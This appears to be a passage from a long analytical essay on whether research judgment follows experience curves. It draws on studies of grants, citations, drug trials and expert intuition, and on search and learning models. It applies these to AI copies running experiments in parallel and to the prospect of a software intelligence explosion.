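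In this model, a small difference in memory decides whether an applicant improves at all. When α is 0.6, an applicant who looks back at only one attempt soon stops improving. Looking back at two gives an exponent of about 0.17, and looking back at three gives 0.375. Remembering more than three, or even every failure, doesn't raise the exponent further.

In the model, the applicant knows how good each component was. A rejected scientist has to work that out, and so does an AI agent whose experiment changed five things at once and failed, so the model doesn't show that a few pages of notes would give an AI system what it needs. Judgment also doesn't improve in the model. Every new version is a random draw, and the thousandth draw is no better on average than the first. The gains come from keeping what works, as in a blind search, so a power law in the quality of someone's attempts isn't by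 itself evidence of better taste.

The data fit several of the model's predictions. Yin and colleagues compared people who eventually succeeded with people who failed and made no further attempt for at least five years. The two groups had failed about equally often, and their first attempts had similar scores. Among those who eventually succeeded, the gaps between failures shrank approximately as a power law, with exponents of 0.36 for grants, 0.51 for start-ups and 0.67 for attacks. The other group showed no such trend. The timing of the first three failures alone predicted the outcome with an accuracy of nearly 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

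An exponent of 0.36 corresponds to a progress ratio of 78%, close to Wright's figure for aircraft labour. But it describes how soon people tried again, and a scientist can learn to write proposals faster without learning to choose better projects. The evidence on quality is weaker. Eventual winners' grant scores improved only weakly between the first and second attempts (p = 0.09), and reviewers set many applications aside without scoring them. The power law gave the better prediction of an individual's final gap between attempts more often than an exponential did, which suggests that averaging across individuals did not create the pattern. Still, the fits cover at most ten failures per scientist, barely more than three doublings.

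### Where a scientist's best paper falls

Citations at least come after the result, whereas reviewers judge a plan before anyone has carried it out. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* that the most cited paper in a scientist's career was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between.

They explained this with a model in which a paper's impact is the product of two numbers. One is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. The other, Q, belongs to the scientist. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the estimate as

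Q = exp(average log citations − μ)

where μ is the average of the luck term on a logarithmic scale. Q differs between scientists but stays constant through a career. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the same model to creative careers and reported results consistent with those for science. If Q measures judgment, people have more or less of it and do not gain any by doing research.

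This finding counts against a steep experience curve that starts with the first paper. Suppose that a paper's chance of being the best of a career is proportional to the hit rate, and that the hit rate follows an 80% curve counted from the first paper. The best paper would then fall in the second half of the sequence about 60% of the time, compared with about 52% on a 95% curve and 50% under random placement. A few hundred careers are enough to distinguish 60% from 50%.

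However, scientists have usually done years of research before their first paper. If that training gives them as much experience as all their papers combined, then under the 80% curve only about 53% of best papers would fall in the second half. Their experience less than doubles between the first paper and the last, and even a steep curve looks nearly flat over a single doubling. An AI system's experience could double ten or more times.

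Other replies are possible, though I find some of them weaker than others would.

Selection may hide some learning. A scientist with a widely cited early paper is more likely to get a post and keep publishing, so long careers will contain more than their share of early successes. Learning may also be hidden because fewer easy problems remain over time. But either effect would have to cancel the learning almost exactly for a scientist's best paper to fall at a random point in their career, and that would be a surprising coincidence across several disciplines.

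Citations are also a poor measure of judgment. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another as evidence that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers. It argues that an extended model of this copying could also explain why some scientists have many high-impact papers. If so, part of Q would reflect papers gaining citations because they had already been cited.

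A more basic problem is that publication records leave out the experiments that led nowhere. Suppose a scientist needs twenty experiments per paper at age thirty and eight at age fifty, and the papers are equally good. Her judgment has improved a great deal, but her citations per paper would stay the same. She might publish more papers a year, though funding and staff also affect how many she publishes.

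*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) also reports a limitation of the constant-Q model, which captures differences between scientists but not how impact changes within a career. People can have temporary runs of unusually strong work. These runs don't fit an experience curve either, since accumulated experience should remain after a run ends.

### Experience in drug development

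Drug companies record their failures, at least after a compound reaches human trials. For each new compound that gets approval, roughly five enter these trials and 250 enter preclinical testing. *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2005) used data on 1,910 compounds from more than 900 firms between 1988 and 2000. It measured a firm's experience by the number of compounds the firm had worked on before the trial, and success by whether the drug completed each phase, which is much closer to a hit rate than citations are.

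Experience made little difference in Phase 1 trials, which test whether a drug is safe in healthy people, but it had large, diminishing returns in Phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works in patients. Danzon and colleagues found no gain from scale beyond a threshold size. Returns that diminish this way could fit a power law or an exponential, and it would be hard to tell which because firms averaged only seven to nine earlier compounds.

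A firm's experience in the same therapeutic category, such as heart disease, had no detectable effect of its own. This is odd if firms were learning which compounds to pick, because that knowledge should be specific to a disease. It makes more sense if they were learning to design trials, manage them and deal with regulators, skills that Danzon and colleagues mention. The result isn't very stable, since an earlier version of the paper, *Productivity in Pharmaceutical Biotechnology R&D* (2003), reported some evidence that category experience helped in phase 2.

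Experience across the whole industry had opposite effects at different stages. Drugs in categories where many firms had worked were more likely to complete phase 1, perhaps because firms learned about safety from one another, but less likely to complete phases 2 and 3. Regulators may have raised their standards in crowded categories, or firms may have used up the easier targets and moved on to harder ones, which would be another case of the thinning pool. Success was also rarer in categories with higher average sales, as one would expect if firms accept a lower chance of success when the potential sales are larger. So even here the hit rate partly reflects which drugs firms chose to pursue.

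Danzon and colleagues also describe a study by Cockburn and Henderson (2001) of development projects at ten large firms. Firms with more research programmes seemed to do better, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. A firm with a long record may do well because it always had a good strategy, rather than because it gained experience.

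Drugs that two firms developed together were more likely to succeed, especially in the later phases and when the firm licensing the drug had more experience than the one that discovered it. An inexperienced firm can apparently benefit from its partner's experience, though that experience may again be in running trials.

Firms can also learn about a task before they do it, which Pisano (1994) called "learning before doing" in a study of how drug makers develop manufacturing processes. Laboratory work sped up development in chemical synthesis, where theory was mature, but not in biotechnology, where firms had to learn more in the plant. Machine-learning researchers can likewise try an idea on a small model first. How much they learn from the small experiment depends on how well the field understands the effect of model size.

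### When experience produces good intuition

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to trust expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. When they tried to settle their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus that intuitive expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

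Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. A nurse sees that an infant is becoming seriously ill because the situation resembles others in her memory, even if she can't name the signs. This requires an environment with signs that reliably predict outcomes, and long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. The signs don't have to predict every outcome. In poker a good bet often loses, but skilled players still learn which bets are good.

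When the conditions aren't met, experience can bring confidence without skill. In a long study by Tetlock, political experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. Because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients he checked, which made his hunches seem correct.

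Experience seems to improve some research judgments but not others. In a review that Kahneman and Klein cite, Shanteau (1992) listed physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the professionals who develop expertise. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various psychological experiments needed, their intuitive answers were poor. Choosing a sample size is part of choosing an experiment, and neither training nor experience had corrected the error. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm among professionals. A single experience curve for "research judgment" may therefore combine skills that improve with practice and skills that don't.

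These conditions come from studies of people, and an AI system might need less regularity. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians and simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Rules have an advantage when the available cues are only weakly predictive, because they can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. A model trained on thousands of experiment records might have the same advantage. But such a rule needs many similar cases, a reliable measure of success, and conditions that don't change too quickly. Frontier research often lacks all three.

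### Machine-learning experiments that could teach judgment

Machine-learning experiments vary widely in how well they meet the two conditions:

| Experiment | Regularity | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing a setting to make a small model train faster | Probably high | A number within minutes or hours |
| Testing on a small model an idea meant for a large one | Depends on whether the effect survives the change of size | Quick for the small model, slow and rare for the large one |
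| Comparing a new method with a baseline that the researcher also tunes | Possibly high | Quick, but easy to bias |
| Choosing a line of research for the next year | Unknown, perhaps low | Late and hard to interpret |

Tuning a small model comes closest to the nurse's situation, but a quick result can still mislead the researcher because training runs vary with their random starting point. If one setting is truly better by 0.2 percentage points, and the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a researcher who runs each setting once will see the worse one score higher about 39% of the time. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 34 runs of each. The researcher's intuition about sample size therefore affects how much they learn from every later experiment.

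The comparison with a baseline can go wrong in the same way as the physician's diagnosis. A researcher who expects a new method to work may spend longer tuning it than the old one. If the new method then wins because of the extra tuning, the researcher still becomes more confident in the original hunch. An automated researcher could make this mistake hundreds of times a day. Giving both methods the same tuning budget would remove much of the problem.

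A system that tests ideas for large models on small ones could develop fractionated expertise. It could become very good at predicting what helps a small model but have almost no practice at predicting what helps a large one. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals and intelligence analysts in a similar position. They get ample feedback on short-term judgments and little on long-term ones, and Kahneman and Klein think this imbalance makes them overconfident.

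Running more copies helps mainly with quick experiments. A thousand copies can complete a thousand small training runs in an afternoon, but they can't find out that quickly whether a research programme will look worthwhile in two years. Unless the developer balances the mix, most of a system's experiments will be the kinds that finish quickly, and any judgment it gains will probably be best for those.

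## Mathematical models of research judgment as a stock of experience

The factory and career records do not explain why improvement should follow a power law, but several mathematical models derive one from simple assumptions about how people search or learn. These assumptions matter for automated research because they lead to different predictions about a system that runs a hundred times as many experiments.

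### Random search

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, argued that earlier theories either disagreed with the evidence or assumed the curve they were supposed to explain. In his own theory, a manufacturer samples methods at random from a fixed population and keeps the cheapest found so far, a process that needs no learning in the usual sense.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, work through the simplest case, where each new cost is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the current best cost is c, the next draw beats it with probability c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. Each success therefore takes about twice as many draws to find as the one before. The lowest cost after n draws averages 1/(1 + n), which soon approaches a 50% curve, where each doubling of the number of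 draws roughly halves the cost.

That is steeper than almost any factory's curve. The slope depends on how rare the good methods are. If the chance of drawing a cost below c is c^γ, the experience exponent is 1/γ. With γ = 3, the progress ratio is 79%, and only one draw in 1,000 costs less than 0.1, compared with one in ten when γ = 1. Muth's theory also fits a slow start, irregular progress and an eventual end to the gains.

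Muth's manufacturer searches blindly, though, so the hit rate falls as 1/n whatever the value of γ. Whether the product follows a 50% curve or a 79% curve, the number of experiments per useful result doubles whenever the total number of experiments doubles.

Economists have applied the same idea to research as a whole. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as a search within a distribution that basic research shifts. If both kinds of research continue at a constant level, technology eventually improves at the same rate as basic knowledge, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* uses a search model to explain why American patents stayed roughly constant for three decades while the number of researchers grew. In the extreme case of pure random search,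 each doubling of the total number of draws yields about 0.7 new records on average, whether the total goes from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million.

A researcher could also try different rules for choosing experiments and keep the one with the best hit rate. Judgment would then improve along Muth's curve, but very slowly. One doubling on an 80% curve raises a hit rate of 5% to 6.25%. A researcher who looks only at hits and misses would need about 5,300 experiments with each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anyone whose judgment improves within a few hundred experiments must therefore be learning more from each one than whether it worked.

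### Designs with interacting parts

In many designs, changing one part affects others. McNerney and colleagues extended Muth's model to cover such designs, simplifying an earlier model by Auerswald and others. In their model, each part affects d parts, including itself. At each attempt, the designer picks a part at random, draws new costs for all the parts it affects, and accepts the change only if their combined cost falls.

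If γ = 1 and a part costs 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a new draw improves it 10% of the time when the part is independent. If it belongs to a group of three parts that have to change together, each costing 0.1, the new total must be below 0.3, which happens about 0.45% of the time. Once the costs have halved, a new draw improves the independent part 5% of the time, but the chance of improving the group has fallen eightfold. The experience exponent is therefore 1/(γd), where d is the number of parts that have to change together.

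| γ × d | Progress ratio | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times |
| 5 | 87% | 32 times |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times |

Having more parts in the whole design lengthens the slow start but doesn't affect the eventual slope. When some parts have more connections than others, the hardest one to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. In simulations of seven-part designs, one such bottleneck produced long periods without progress and occasional large jumps. A developer watching one automated research project could easily mistake such a pause for the end of learning.

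A recipe for training a language model also has interacting parts. For example, the best step size depends on the batch size, so a researcher who changes one may have to retune the other. An experienced researcher knows which settings interact and which can be tested separately. Knowing this reduces the number of settings that have to change at once, which steepens the curve.

The model leaves out knowledge of this kind. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better than the random designer in their model by drawing on science and past designs. They also note that cumulative production is only a proxy for the number of attempts, and that economists disagree about the best proxy. An automated researcher that logs every experiment would not need a proxy, because its attempts could be counted directly.

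### Learning with a ceiling

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, describe someone who learns from evidence, such as a surgeon deciding how to perform an operation. The best decision varies from patient to patient around an average θ, which the surgeon doesn't know at first. After each operation, the surgeon learns what would have been best for that patient, which is a noisy estimate of θ.

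If V is the surgeon's initial uncertainty about θ (as a variance) and W is the variance between patients, the expected efficiency after t operations is

efficiency = A × (1 − W − VW/(W + tV))

The last term, the loss from not knowing θ, shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/t. The loss from W never goes away, because even a surgeon who knows the average perfectly can't foresee everything about the next patient. The avoidable loss therefore follows a 50% curve in the long run, and efficiency levels off at A × (1 − W).

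With a single decision, the model learned too quickly to match some real activities. Surgeons keep improving after hundreds of operations. Jovanovic and Nyarko therefore let an activity consist of several decisions and multiplied their efficiencies, so that one bad decision can spoil the rest. In an invented example with V = 0.4, W = 0.2 and independent decisions, the share of the ceiling that the learner reaches is as follows:

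| Earlier attempts | One decision | Five decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 83% | 40% |
| 4 | 94% | 75% |
| 9 | 97% | 88% |

The complex activity takes longer to learn but has far more room for improvement. Jovanovic and Nyarko found the same pattern when they fitted the model to twelve learning processes. Activities with larger total gains tended to be more complex, take longer to learn, and produce bigger differences between learners.

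Multiplication seems a reasonable way to model research, because an experiment on a good question is still wasted if the baseline is poor or the sample too small. In the model, people who begin with identical knowledge can end up with very different efficiencies because they have seen different evidence. The efficiencies of AI copies that don't pool their results could diverge in the same way.

A serious weakness of the model as an account of research judgment is that the surgeon learns the same amount whatever he decides, so he never has to choose between doing well now and learning more for later. A researcher chooses experiments largely for what they will reveal, so poor judgment leaves less to learn from, which could make progress slow at first and faster later.

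In *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), Jovanovic and Nyarko modeled how people switch between technologies. Each technology limits how productive its users can become, so productivity can keep growing only if people keep switching to better ones. People lose part of their expertise when they switch, and they lose more when the leap is bigger. An expert may therefore stay with an old technology that a beginner would abandon.

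Suppose a researcher on the 80% curve has run 10,000 experiments and now needs 4.5 for each useful result. A new kind of model arrives, and only a tenth of the old experience applies to it. The effective count drops to 1,000, and each useful result now takes about 9.5 experiments. The researcher has to run another 9,000 to get back to 4.5. Switching is still worthwhile if the new field has enough left to discover, but a system rewarded for its hit rate over the next month would have an incentive to stay in the old one.

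### Experience that accumulates and goes out of date

Many research fields change gradually, month by month. One proposal in the debate over automated AI research treats judgment as a stock that loses value over time, like the stock of experience in models of factory forgetting. A researcher adds to it by observing experiments, in person or through other people's reports, and loses part of it as the research frontier moves.

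The proposal is a verbal one. The simplest way to write it down is

K(next month) = (1 − δ) × K + s × E

K is the stock of useful experience and E the number of experiments observed in a month. Sample efficiency, s, is the amount of experience the researcher gains from each one, and δ is the share of the stock that goes out of date each month. The stock stops growing when the monthly loss δK equals the monthly gain sE, which gives a steady state of

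K = sE/δ

Take s = 1 and E = 100. If 5% of experience goes out of date each month, the stock settles at 2,000. If the figure is 20%, it settles at 500. On an 80% curve the researcher in the slower field ends up with a hit rate 56% higher, although both run the same number of experiments. (All these values are invented, since nobody has measured s or δ for research judgment, and even the measurements of forgetting in factories are weak.)

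Newcomers also catch up faster when δ is high. A newcomer with no experience reaches 46% of the steady state after a year in the slow field and 93% in the fast one. For the same reason, a developer can't gain a lasting advantage by training a system once on old lab notebooks and interviews with experts. If that training is equivalent to 10,000 experiments, about 5,400 remain after a year when δ is 5%, but fewer than 700 when δ is 20%.

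Suppose the developer doubles E and δ stays the same. The steady-state stock doubles and the hit rate rises by 25%. Since the system also runs twice as many experiments, it gets 2.5 times as many useful results each month.

This assumes that other people determine how fast the field advances, which is plausible for a small laboratory. But a developer that runs most of the experiments in its field will itself advance the field. If δ rises in proportion to E, doubling the experiments doubles both the gains and the losses, so the steady-state stock does not change. The table compares the two cases with an intermediate one, in which δ is 4% plus one percentage point for every 100 monthly experiments.

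| Experiments a month | Hit rate, δ fixed at 5% | Hit rate, δ partly driven by E | Hit rate, δ proportional to E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 1.00 |

Hit rates are relative to the first row. With ten times as many experiments, the developer gets 21 times as many useful results in the first case but only ten times as many in the last.

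The conclusion also holds if δ depends only on useful results, on the grounds that failed experiments don't move the frontier. The number of useful results is E times the hit rate, so E still appears in both the gains and the losses and cancels out. Doubling sample efficiency, s, does raise the hit rate, by 25% when δ is proportional to E and by about 18% when δ is proportional to useful results. Experience that generalises further would also help, because the same movement of the frontier would make less of it obsolete.

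Pooling experience across AI copies can also raise the stock. If it takes 1,000 experiments to move a field forward by one step, a human expert may take part in ten of them, while AI copies that share everything observe all 1,000. On an 80% curve, observing a hundred times as many experiments raises the hit rate 4.4 times. This estimate ignores any loss from running the experiments in parallel. It also overstates the copies' advantage, because human experts learn from colleagues and publications. If that gives the expert the equivalent of 100 experiments, the copies' hit rate is only 2.1 times the expert's. A system that already observes everything in its field can't repeat the gain.

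A system with little experience might instead think longer about each choice. Suppose it generates many proposals whose true values follow a bell curve, scores them, and runs the highest-scoring one. If the scores were perfect, the best of 10 proposals would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would be 2.5, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2. Each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before.

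The scores aren't perfect, and their accuracy is a large part of judgment. If their correlation with the true values is 0.2, the highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals is on average 0.65 standard deviations better than a random one. With a correlation of 0.4, the highest-scoring of ten is 0.62 better. Doubling the correlation therefore helps almost as much as having a hundred times as many proposals. Real deliberation can do better than this by improving earlier proposals instead of starting afresh, but misjudging which ones are promising would misdirect the improvements too.

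### A steeper slope or a higher plateau

A more intelligent researcher should learn more from each experiment. People who study how fast an AI-run economy could grow disagree about how greater intelligence affects the experience curve. Their argument concerns robots and factories, but it applies just as well to experiments.

One side expects a one-off gain. If a superintelligent system learns ten times as much from each unit, then it behaves as though it had produced ten times as many:

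cost = a × (10x)^(−b)

On logarithmic axes, the line moves down but keeps its slope. On an 80% curve, the system's costs are 52% lower than people's at every level of output, and each doubling of output still reduces them by 20%.

The other side expects a steeper slope. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, which earlier cultures might have achieved only after a thousand failures. Defenders of the one-off gain reply that if the slopes differ, the better learner's advantage keeps growing, and it isn't obvious why it should. For example, a 64% curve has twice the exponent of an 80% curve. If both learners start at the same cost, the one on the 64% curve needs 10 units to reach the cost that the other reaches after 100, so it learns ten times as much per unit. To match the cost that the slower learner reaches after a million units, it needs only 1,000, so the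 ratio has grown from 10 to 1,000.

But it would grow if the slower learner stopped improving. One participant imagined ten-year-olds running a robot factory, who might never produce a cheap robot however many they built, while adults would continue down the curve. Both sides could accept that people might stop improving at a point where a superintelligent system would continue, and that a series of one-off gains, each from a better method of learning, could look like a steeper slope for a long time.

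The formal models give a more precise answer because they separate several things that "intelligence" might mean. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, better initial knowledge reduces V, so the learner starts closer to the ceiling. A surgeon with better scans can foresee more about each patient, which reduces W and raises the ceiling. Neither change affects the long-run slope, since the avoidable loss still falls as 1/t. This supports the first side, but with a higher plateau.

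The search model supports the second side more. A system that makes ten attempts in the time people need for one gets only the one-off gain. But McNerney and colleagues note that γ reflects the effectiveness of inventors as well as the difficulty of the problem, and a smaller γ means a steeper slope. The slope also becomes steeper if a designer finds a way to change three parts separately when others have to change them together. At the extreme, a designer who always has the same chance of cutting the current cost by 10% would follow an exponential curve, which eventually falls faster than any power law. No real designer could sustain that for long, because improvements become harder to find as the cost approaches its floor.

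The historical evidence doesn't settle the dispute. One participant predicted that car companies would have different slopes, and Searle's wartime finding that shipyards differed more than vessel types did suggests the same. But plants with different starting points can show different slopes over a few doublings even if their curves eventually run parallel. For research judgment, the plateau probably matters sooner than the slope, because the hit rate can't exceed 100% and no one can fully predict the outcome of a frontier experiment.

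### From one field to another

All the calculations so far treat experience as a single quantity, as if an experiment in one field taught a researcher the same amount about every other field. Whether judgment carries over between fields affects how much AI systems could gain from automating AI research alone. If it does, a system that has run millions of machine-learning experiments might soon choose good chemistry experiments too.

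Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they practise and that these skills don't transfer easily. For example, language models beat law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites the company Mechanize, which says an engineer may spend a week building a training environment to correct one observed failure. If skills transferred easily, Reed reasons, developers wouldn't need to work through failures one by one.

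Reed argues that the relevant data don't exist for most tasks, in answer to the usual reply that future systems will learn much more from the same data. The internet has a lot of advice about negotiation but very few complete records of negotiations, so a model learns to write plausible advice but gets no evidence of whether the advice works. In the stock equation, new experience is s × E, so if E is zero, raising s adds nothing.

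Reed argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because a system that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation rewards the right behaviour. He says that on one benchmark of software repairs, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. He also argues that some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a product.

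Reed concedes that part of this is guesswork, and warns at the outset that he makes some claims flippantly. His strongest point is about fields where a system has had no practice. It applies less to AI research, because a laboratory can generate its own machine-learning experiments, and Reed himself makes an exception for coding. But he doubts that an isolated laboratory could recognise the best general learning algorithm, because it would need to compare the candidates on a wide range of real problems.

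Those who expect more transfer argue that someone who can plan and carry out long projects in one demanding field has skills that are useful in most others. They also argue that a system that learns faster than people do can quickly collect the specialised knowledge it lacks, through interviews, robots, or workers who wear cameras and follow its instructions. On this view, AI systems could gather more experience in under a year than a human expert gets in a lifetime.

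Sceptics respond that the amount of data matters less than how close it is to the frontier. Old records and interviews describe a field as it was, so judgment learned from them may not be enough for new experiments. Advocates reply that human experts also have little frontier experience.

The two positions are easier to compare if judgment has a general part and a specialised part. The general part, such as knowing how to design a control or when to repeat a measurement, is useful in almost any field, while specialised judgment, such as a sense of which catalyst is worth trying, comes only from experience in chemistry. The drug-trial records, in which only a firm's overall experience seemed to help, loosely fit this division.

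Suppose a system with 10,000 machine-learning experiments moves into chemistry, and each one counts for a hundredth of a chemistry experiment, so it starts with the equivalent of 100 chemistry experiments. On an 80% curve, it needs about 760 more to double its hit rate, which takes more than seven months in a laboratory that runs 100 a month. If the system learns ten times as much from each new experiment, it needs only 76 and finishes within the first month. Greater sample efficiency can therefore achieve most of what the optimists hope for once a laboratory is running, but it does not remove the need to build the laboratory.

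The same problem can arise within AI research. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 small experiments and five full-scale training runs a year. If each small experiment provides a hundredth as much information about large models as a full-scale run, the small experiments together contribute twenty times as much to the system's judgment about large models as the five full-scale runs. If the small experiments provide no such information, the system can learn about large models from only five runs a year, however many copies of it the developer adds. Controlled tests of transfer between tasks could help the developer find out which case is closer to the truth.

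## Serial and parallel experiments in theory: what each does to the slope

One copy of an AI researcher needs 10,000 rounds to run 10,000 experiments, while a thousand copies need only ten. But the thousand copies choose each batch of experiments before seeing any of its results. The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much experience they lose by doing so.

Suppose k copies simultaneously run one experiment each, then pool their results. Together they add k^λ units of experience, where one unit is what a single copy gains from an experiment it chose after seeing all earlier results. A thousand simultaneous experiments are worth a thousand serial ones if λ is 1, about 32 if λ is 0.5, and one if λ is 0. λ would be 0 if all the copies picked the same experiment and its result contained no random noise.

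### A constant number of copies

After T rounds with k copies, the total number of experiments is n = kT. The accumulated experience is

x = k^λ × T = n × k^(λ−1)

Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a × k^(b(1−λ)) × n^(−b)

The number of copies appears only in the middle factor, which stays the same as n grows. On logarithmic axes, the line for a thousand copies therefore runs parallel to the line for one copy. With λ at 0.5 on an 80% curve, the thousand-copy line is higher by a factor of three. Running experiments in parallel raises the cost at any given total number of experiments, but each doubling of that total still cuts the cost by 20%.

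The table shows this calculation for several ways of running up to 10,000 experiments. "Cost" again means the number of experiments per useful result, so a system that started at 100 and ended at 16% of that would need 16 experiments per useful result.

| Copies | Rounds | λ | Units of experience | Final cost as a share of the starting cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | any | 10,000 | 5% |
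| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 316 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 10 | any | 10 | 48% |

The first four rows compare equal numbers of experiments, and the single copy does at least as well as the thousand. The last row compares equal dates. If a round takes a day, the single copy needs more than 27 years to reach 5%. After ten days it is still at 48%, while the thousand copies have reached 16% if λ is 0.5. Even in the worst case, they do no worse than the single copy. Whether parallel work looks wasteful depends on whether the developer is short of computing power or time.

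More generally, k copies need k^(1−λ) times as many experiments as one copy to reach the same cost, and they finish in 1/k^λ of the rounds. With λ at 0.5, a thousand copies need about 32 times as many experiments and finish in about 1/32 of the rounds. They would reach 5% after roughly 316 rounds and 316,000 experiments.

The same formula applies to an earlier example, in which a researcher that had run 100 experiments gained 9,900 more in a single round. If λ is 0.5, the round adds about 100 units of experience, so the researcher's successor needs 16 experiments per useful result, down from 20. One isolated copy would do as well after another 100 experiments in series. The successor would get down to 4.5 only if λ were 1.

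### A growing number of copies

Developers are unlikely to keep the number of copies constant. Suppose it grows as a power of the number of rounds, so that round t has t^g copies. Adding up the rounds gives, approximately,

n = T^(1+g) / (1+g)

x = T^(1+gλ) / (1+gλ)

Eliminating T shows that x grows in proportion to n^((1+gλ)/(1+g)). A developer who plots cost against the total number of experiments will therefore measure

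measured exponent = b(1 + gλ) / (1 + g)

This equals b only if g is 0 or λ is 1. If the number of copies grows exponentially, n eventually grows in proportion to k and x in proportion to k^λ, so the measured exponent approaches b × λ.

| Number of copies | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Grows in proportion to rounds (g = 1) | 80% | 85% | 89% |
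| Grows as the square of rounds (g = 2) | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| Grows exponentially | 80% | 89% | approaches 100% |

Every entry is based on a true 80% curve. The curve looks flatter because the system runs its early experiments in small groups and its later ones in large groups, where each experiment adds less experience. Doubling the total number of experiments therefore less than doubles the experience.

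A developer who measures an 89% curve while the number of copies is growing may conclude that the system learns slowly, but the curve would gradually steepen back to 80% if the growth stopped. A developer who measures an 80% curve with a constant number of copies and then plans for exponential growth would expect a thousandfold increase in experiments to cut the cost to about a ninth. With λ at 0.5, the cost would fall only to a third.

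Growth in the number of copies has the opposite effect when cost is plotted against time. If the number of copies doubles every month and λ is 0.5, experience doubles every two months, and the cost falls by 20% each time. With a constant number of copies, a developer in the twentieth month waits until the fortieth for the next 20% fall.

A single plot can't separate b from λ. A measured exponent of 0.24 could come from an 80% curve with λ at 0.5 and a steadily growing number of copies, or from an 85% curve with no parallel loss. Two runs with constant but different numbers of copies would separate them, since the slope of either line gives b and the gap between the lines then gives λ. For example, on an 80% curve with λ at 0.5, a hundred copies should reach 48% of the single copy's cost after the same number of rounds.

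### The idea production function

Growth economists use the same exponent in a formula for research as a whole, the idea production function, which they associate with the economist Charles Jones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a version of it to AI companies. In simplified notation,

rate of increase of A = θ × A^φ × S^λ

Here A is the quality of a company's algorithms, θ is a constant, and S is research effort, which combines computing power with the work of human or AI researchers. The exponent λ is the penalty for parallel work. The exponent φ describes how the difficulty of research changes as algorithms improve. When φ is below 1, each 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

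This formula contains an experience curve. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives, for φ below 1 and once the starting level no longer matters,

A = ((1 − φ) × θ × X)^(1/(1−φ))

where X is cumulative effective effort, the running total of S^λ. If S is the number of copies and time runs in rounds, X is the same quantity as the experience x above. Treating 1/A as a unit cost then gives Wright's law with an exponent of b = 1/(1 − φ). An 80% curve corresponds to φ of about −2.1 and a 50% curve to φ of 0.

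So the difficulty of finding ideas sets the slope, and the parallel penalty affects only how quickly the researcher moves along the curve. But A measures the product of research, so a company's algorithms could follow this law even if its researchers never got better at choosing experiments, as in Muth's blind search. Applying the formula to researchers' judgment requires assuming that the hit rate rises with effective effort in the same way, which nothing in the growth literature establishes.

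The formula matters for automated research because better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. If S rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than 1 − φ, which is the same as b × λ being greater than 1. This product is also the exponent that a developer would measure while the number of copies grows exponentially, so analysts can estimate it by dividing the historical growth rate of algorithm quality by that of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a simple economic model of this kind to ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up after automation. If algorithms improved only along an 80% curve, b × λ could not exceed 0.32 and the feedback would die away. (The values that forecasters actually use are higher.)

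### A ceiling on useful copies

A constant λ implies, oddly, that a developer who adds enough copies can reduce the cost to any level, however short the time available. On an 80% curve with λ at 0.5, 27 billion copies would cut the cost to 1% of its starting level in ten rounds, and 2.7 trillion copies would do it in one.

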